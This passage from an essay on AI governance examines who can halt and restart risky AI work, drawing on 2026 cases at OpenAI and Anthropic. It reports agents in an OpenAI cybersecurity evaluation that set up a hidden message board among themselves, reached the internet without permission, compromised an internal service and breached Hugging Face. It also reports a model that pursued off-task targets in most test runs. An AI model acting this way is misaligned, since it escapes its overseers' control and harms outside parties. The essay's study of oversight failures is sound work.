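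The survey figures also look optimistic for AI because its hazards can be hidden, and the 39 percent applies only to acts that employees had already recognised as unsafe. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten employees can each halt a model and each would notice 30 percent of real dangers. If they act on only 39 percent of the dangers they notice, together they would catch about 71 percent of dangers instead of 97 percent. They would catch even fewer if they waited for one another, as the refinery workers apparently did.

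Pilots rarely use go-arounds, even though they delay a landing by only minutes, so keeping holds short may not be enough to persuade AI staff to call them. The water crews suggest another approach. A company could let a tester move a suspicious training job to a more closely monitored system, where it would continue. This is easier to ask for than a halt, and colleagues have less reason to resent it. It wouldn't help with publishing a model's weights, because there is no safer system to move that work to.

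For approvals that take weeks, experience with ethics review suggests giving reviewers enough staff and not having several groups repeat the same check. A company whose safety, security and legal teams each had to approve the same test report could end up like the Canadian project.

The industries also differ in who enforces the rules. A university cannot exempt itself from the research rule when a study is urgent, and an offshore operator answers to a federal regulator if it punishes someone for stopping dangerous work. An AI company usually creates its own halt power, although California can fine a company that breaks its published framework. Toyota's cord shows that a company can maintain such a power voluntarily, but Toyota pays for much of the damage when a faulty car leaves the factory. An AI company loses revenue when it halts a release, while most of the harm from a wrongful approval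 could fall on people outside it, so it has less reason than Toyota to want its staff to halt work.

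## What happened when AI companies had reason to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models for safety reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also let a test continue after its staff saw signs of trouble. The companies usually explain why they stopped but rarely name the person who made that decision. They have not named the person who let the work resume in any of these cases.

| Case | Who noticed a problem | Who could stop the work | Who did | How long it stopped | Who let it resume |
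|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at OpenAI, before May 2026 | Not published | Safety and Security Committee; chief executive | The committee, by request | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation, June 27 | On-call staff | Probably the on-call staff; chief executive | Nobody | It continued | No stop to lift |
| The same evaluations, July 4 to 7 | Incident responders, after a crash | Incident responders; chief executive | The crash, then the responders | Two or three days | Not published |
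| The same evaluation, July 19 | Incident responders, after an alert | Incident responders; chief executive | Incident responders | Still disabled in late July | Not published |
| OpenAI's most advanced training, summer 2026 | Incident responders and the staff testing Astra | Chief executive; board, by reversal | Leadership, presumably | Two weeks for some training, until August 28 for the largest run | Not published |
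| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Chief executive, apparently | Chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, by not approving | Leadership, presumably | At least six weeks | Nobody yet |

### Delays that OpenAI's committee requested

The testimony mentioned earlier came from Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information before a "final review" had the same effect on many other occasions.

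This is the best public evidence that anyone at a leading AI company has used a formal power to hold up a release, but OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, what worried it, how long the delays lasted or who decided the problem was solved. It is also unclear whether the two requests came before or after October 2025, when OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general made the committee's power harder to withdraw.

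The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays. If OpenAI holds a model back until directors receive the data they requested, the committee can delay it without ordering a halt or even objecting, which is close to joint approval. OpenAI deliberately denied its internal advisers this ability, but its directors seem to have it. Not For Private Gain says the committee is supposed to have a contractual approval right. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether every major release has to pass the final review.

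Kolter reported no pushback. That could be because the company respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that the company could easily accept. Without pushback, the committee had no need to overrule Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if he badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

Critics also doubt that the committee is independent enough, or well enough staffed, to find problems for itself. The nonprofit it belongs to made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and had no chief executive of its own by September. The coalition Not For Private Gain counts six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two others, who joined in July, run companies that are OpenAI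 customers. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so when the coalition reported in September.

Taylor told the court that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the corporation's releases. None of this shows that the committee has misjudged a model. But directors without their own staff depend on employees to notice and report dangers, and that summer the warnings didn't even reach the managers who needed them.

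### An evaluation that continued by default

On May 12, the date of the transcript with Kolter's testimony, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed and grew into the improvised message board that an internal team noticed in late May. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what it did with the information.

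OpenAI's technical report on the incident confirms that on June 27 the on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the message board, and "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, but OpenAI doesn't say who. Responders stopped the same evaluation three weeks later, so the on-call staff could probably have stopped it in June if they had thought it necessary. The evaluation would continue unless someone intervened, so their advice was enough to keep it running.

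The on-call staff had correctly identified the source of the alert, but they seem to have had no rule about what to do next. If OpenAI had already had its 30-minute rule and had classed the alert as critical, the staff would have had to pause the evaluation regardless of how they judged the danger, because the alert was real.

Late on July 4, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The next day, responders found that the service had been thoroughly compromised. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

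The restart was arguably a worse mistake than the advice in June. Stopping the evaluation in June would have interrupted colleagues' work, but by July 7 the evaluations were already off and could have stayed off without anyone doing anything. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. One team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had seen it eight days before the crash was investigated. If restarting had required a written explanation of what the agents had been doing, someone might have connected these observations.

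The interruption lasted about as long as the three-day hold described earlier, so a time limit alone would not have helped. OpenAI also needed to decide what it had to find out before resuming. It gives the date of the restart and the repairs made beforehand, but doesn't say who approved the restart or whether anyone had to.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI's responders back to the evaluation, and they began stopping it about five and a half hours later. This was 22 days after the on-call staff advised against stopping it, and six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the two incidents and informed Hugging Face on July 20, and made its own role public on July 21.

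Stopping everything connected with the model took longer. OpenAI had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down by July 23, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. But on July 29 it found and shut down another copy from the same family. Even a safety officer with full authority to stop a model could not have stopped a copy they didn't know was running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company.

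The committee's power to halt releases might not have covered any of this, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new security controls, but this shows only that the directors were informed afterwards.

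A needless halt on June 27 would have delayed some test results, but letting the evaluation continue cost far more. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites expert estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power for the investigation alone, and the company later paused much more valuable work. The comparison was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were false alarms, and if there were hundreds, stopping for each of them would have been expensive. The company also seems slightly unsure how much to blame its staff. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

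OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff called about the most severe alerts can now end the experiments involved. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the call within a short time, which would make stopping the default, as it is on Toyota's assembly line.

### The pauses before Astra's release

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

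OpenAI acted quickly and before it was certain, but the pause was only partial, although its Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would "slow down" Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, and work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical.

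Forlini describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and mentions the framework's rule for Critical models. But OpenAI later explained that it paused this training, including some of Astra's, after the Hugging Face incident, to make its systems more secure. It has not published the exact dates. This pause therefore shows that leaders react when something has gone badly wrong and embarrassed them publicly. The narrower pause of August 7 is better evidence that the framework's written rules work.

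OpenAI says "we" made all these decisions. The framework assigns them to the chief executive, and Altman publicly supported them. In ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), he calls for shared industry-wide safety standards but adds that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Fear of losing ground to rivals therefore did not prevent a chief executive from stopping some work, though customer products and smaller training runs continued.

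OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. On August 18 it said it first wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. That day its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 and explained on September 1 that new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

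OpenAI did publish results from a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets placed outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in that incident, tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of runs when it lacked its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, and more training could change how they behave. OpenAI did not publish the standard the run had to meet or show how these results satisfied it.

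Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should already have written down. The company restarted the run without first making the planned update to its framework, and in July it had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework. A company that decides which safeguards are sufficient while an expensive run is waiting has an obvious reason to set the standard at whatever it has just achieved. New safeguards can still be good, and the incident had taught OpenAI things that an older standard would probably have missed.

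The technical report states that OpenAI's repairs and investigation were subject to its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' committee. The report does not state that either body had to consent before training resumed. If the framework applied as written, the advisory group could recommend keeping the run on hold, but the chief executive could restart it anyway.

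### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay seems to have begun with a change of mind by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. No alert or incident preceded it. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. On November 30, he announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

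In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei attributes the decision to "we". Under the strict reading of Anthropic's policy, either he or the Responsible Scaling Officer could have kept the run from starting by refusing to approve it. In the passage, Amodei doesn't say whether the officer asked for the delay, agreed to it or played no part. He also doesn't say who will decide in January whether the company's alignment and security are good enough.

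Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay to the run (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Both assessments could be right, because a company's training schedule is only one influence on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and so does work at other companies. The forecast also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time, and six weeks could be very useful for security and alignment work even if the capabilities arrive almost as soon. One reader of the announcement, RogerDearnaley, noted that Anthropic was also moving a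 significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time the world needs. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei opposes a pause, but adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". As with the delay, he doesn't say who would make that judgement.

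Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, introduced at the same time, may be a more useful template for dividing the two powers because it acts as a short, automatic hold. Testers get time to find a problem before the model helps to build its successor, without having to persuade a manager to wait. But a tester who is still worried after two weeks needs some other power to extend the wait.

### Formal powers and the chief executive's choice

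None of these cases shows anyone using a formal halt power to overrule a chief executive who wanted to continue. The committee met no resistance, nobody is known to have defended the evaluation that responders stopped in July, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the longer pauses. The cases therefore do not show whether a safety officer's halt would survive a serious dispute.

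Altman and Amodei both accepted delays that their rivals had not promised to match, which does count against the strongest version of the argument from commercial pressure. A defender of leaving both powers with the chief executive could add that these were the largest stops on record at either company, and that a safety officer might have struggled to order anything comparable. A stop requires someone to redirect staff and computing power and absorb the cost, which is much easier for the person who runs the company.

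But a chief executive who is willing to stop can act only on what he knows. OpenAI's leadership had the authority to stop the evaluation on June 27, but probably nobody had told Altman there was a decision to make. A veto would not have helped the on-call staff either, because they saw no need to stop. A rule that kept the evaluation off in July until someone outside the team approved the restart might have helped more.

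The committee's experience supports the same conclusion. It could delay models because they were submitted to it for review before release, so it didn't have to find out about them on its own. The evaluation didn't require such a review, and it continued despite two warnings.

Another weakness of the chief executives' pauses is that the people who chose to stop apparently also chose when to resume. This may not matter if they judge well, but it would if pressure to restart grew as a pause became more expensive. Ten days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, it had described its own delays as costly. Requiring independent approval for restarts would still have let Altman pause, and would have given outsiders more reason to trust the decision of August 28.

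All this evidence comes from a few cases that happened to become public. Companies have much more reason to announce pauses that make them look responsible than to publish warnings they dismissed. The public learned of the committee's two delays because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, and of the advice on June 27 because the evaluation ended in an attack on another company. If staff dismissed similar warnings and no harm followed, those warnings would probably have stayed private.
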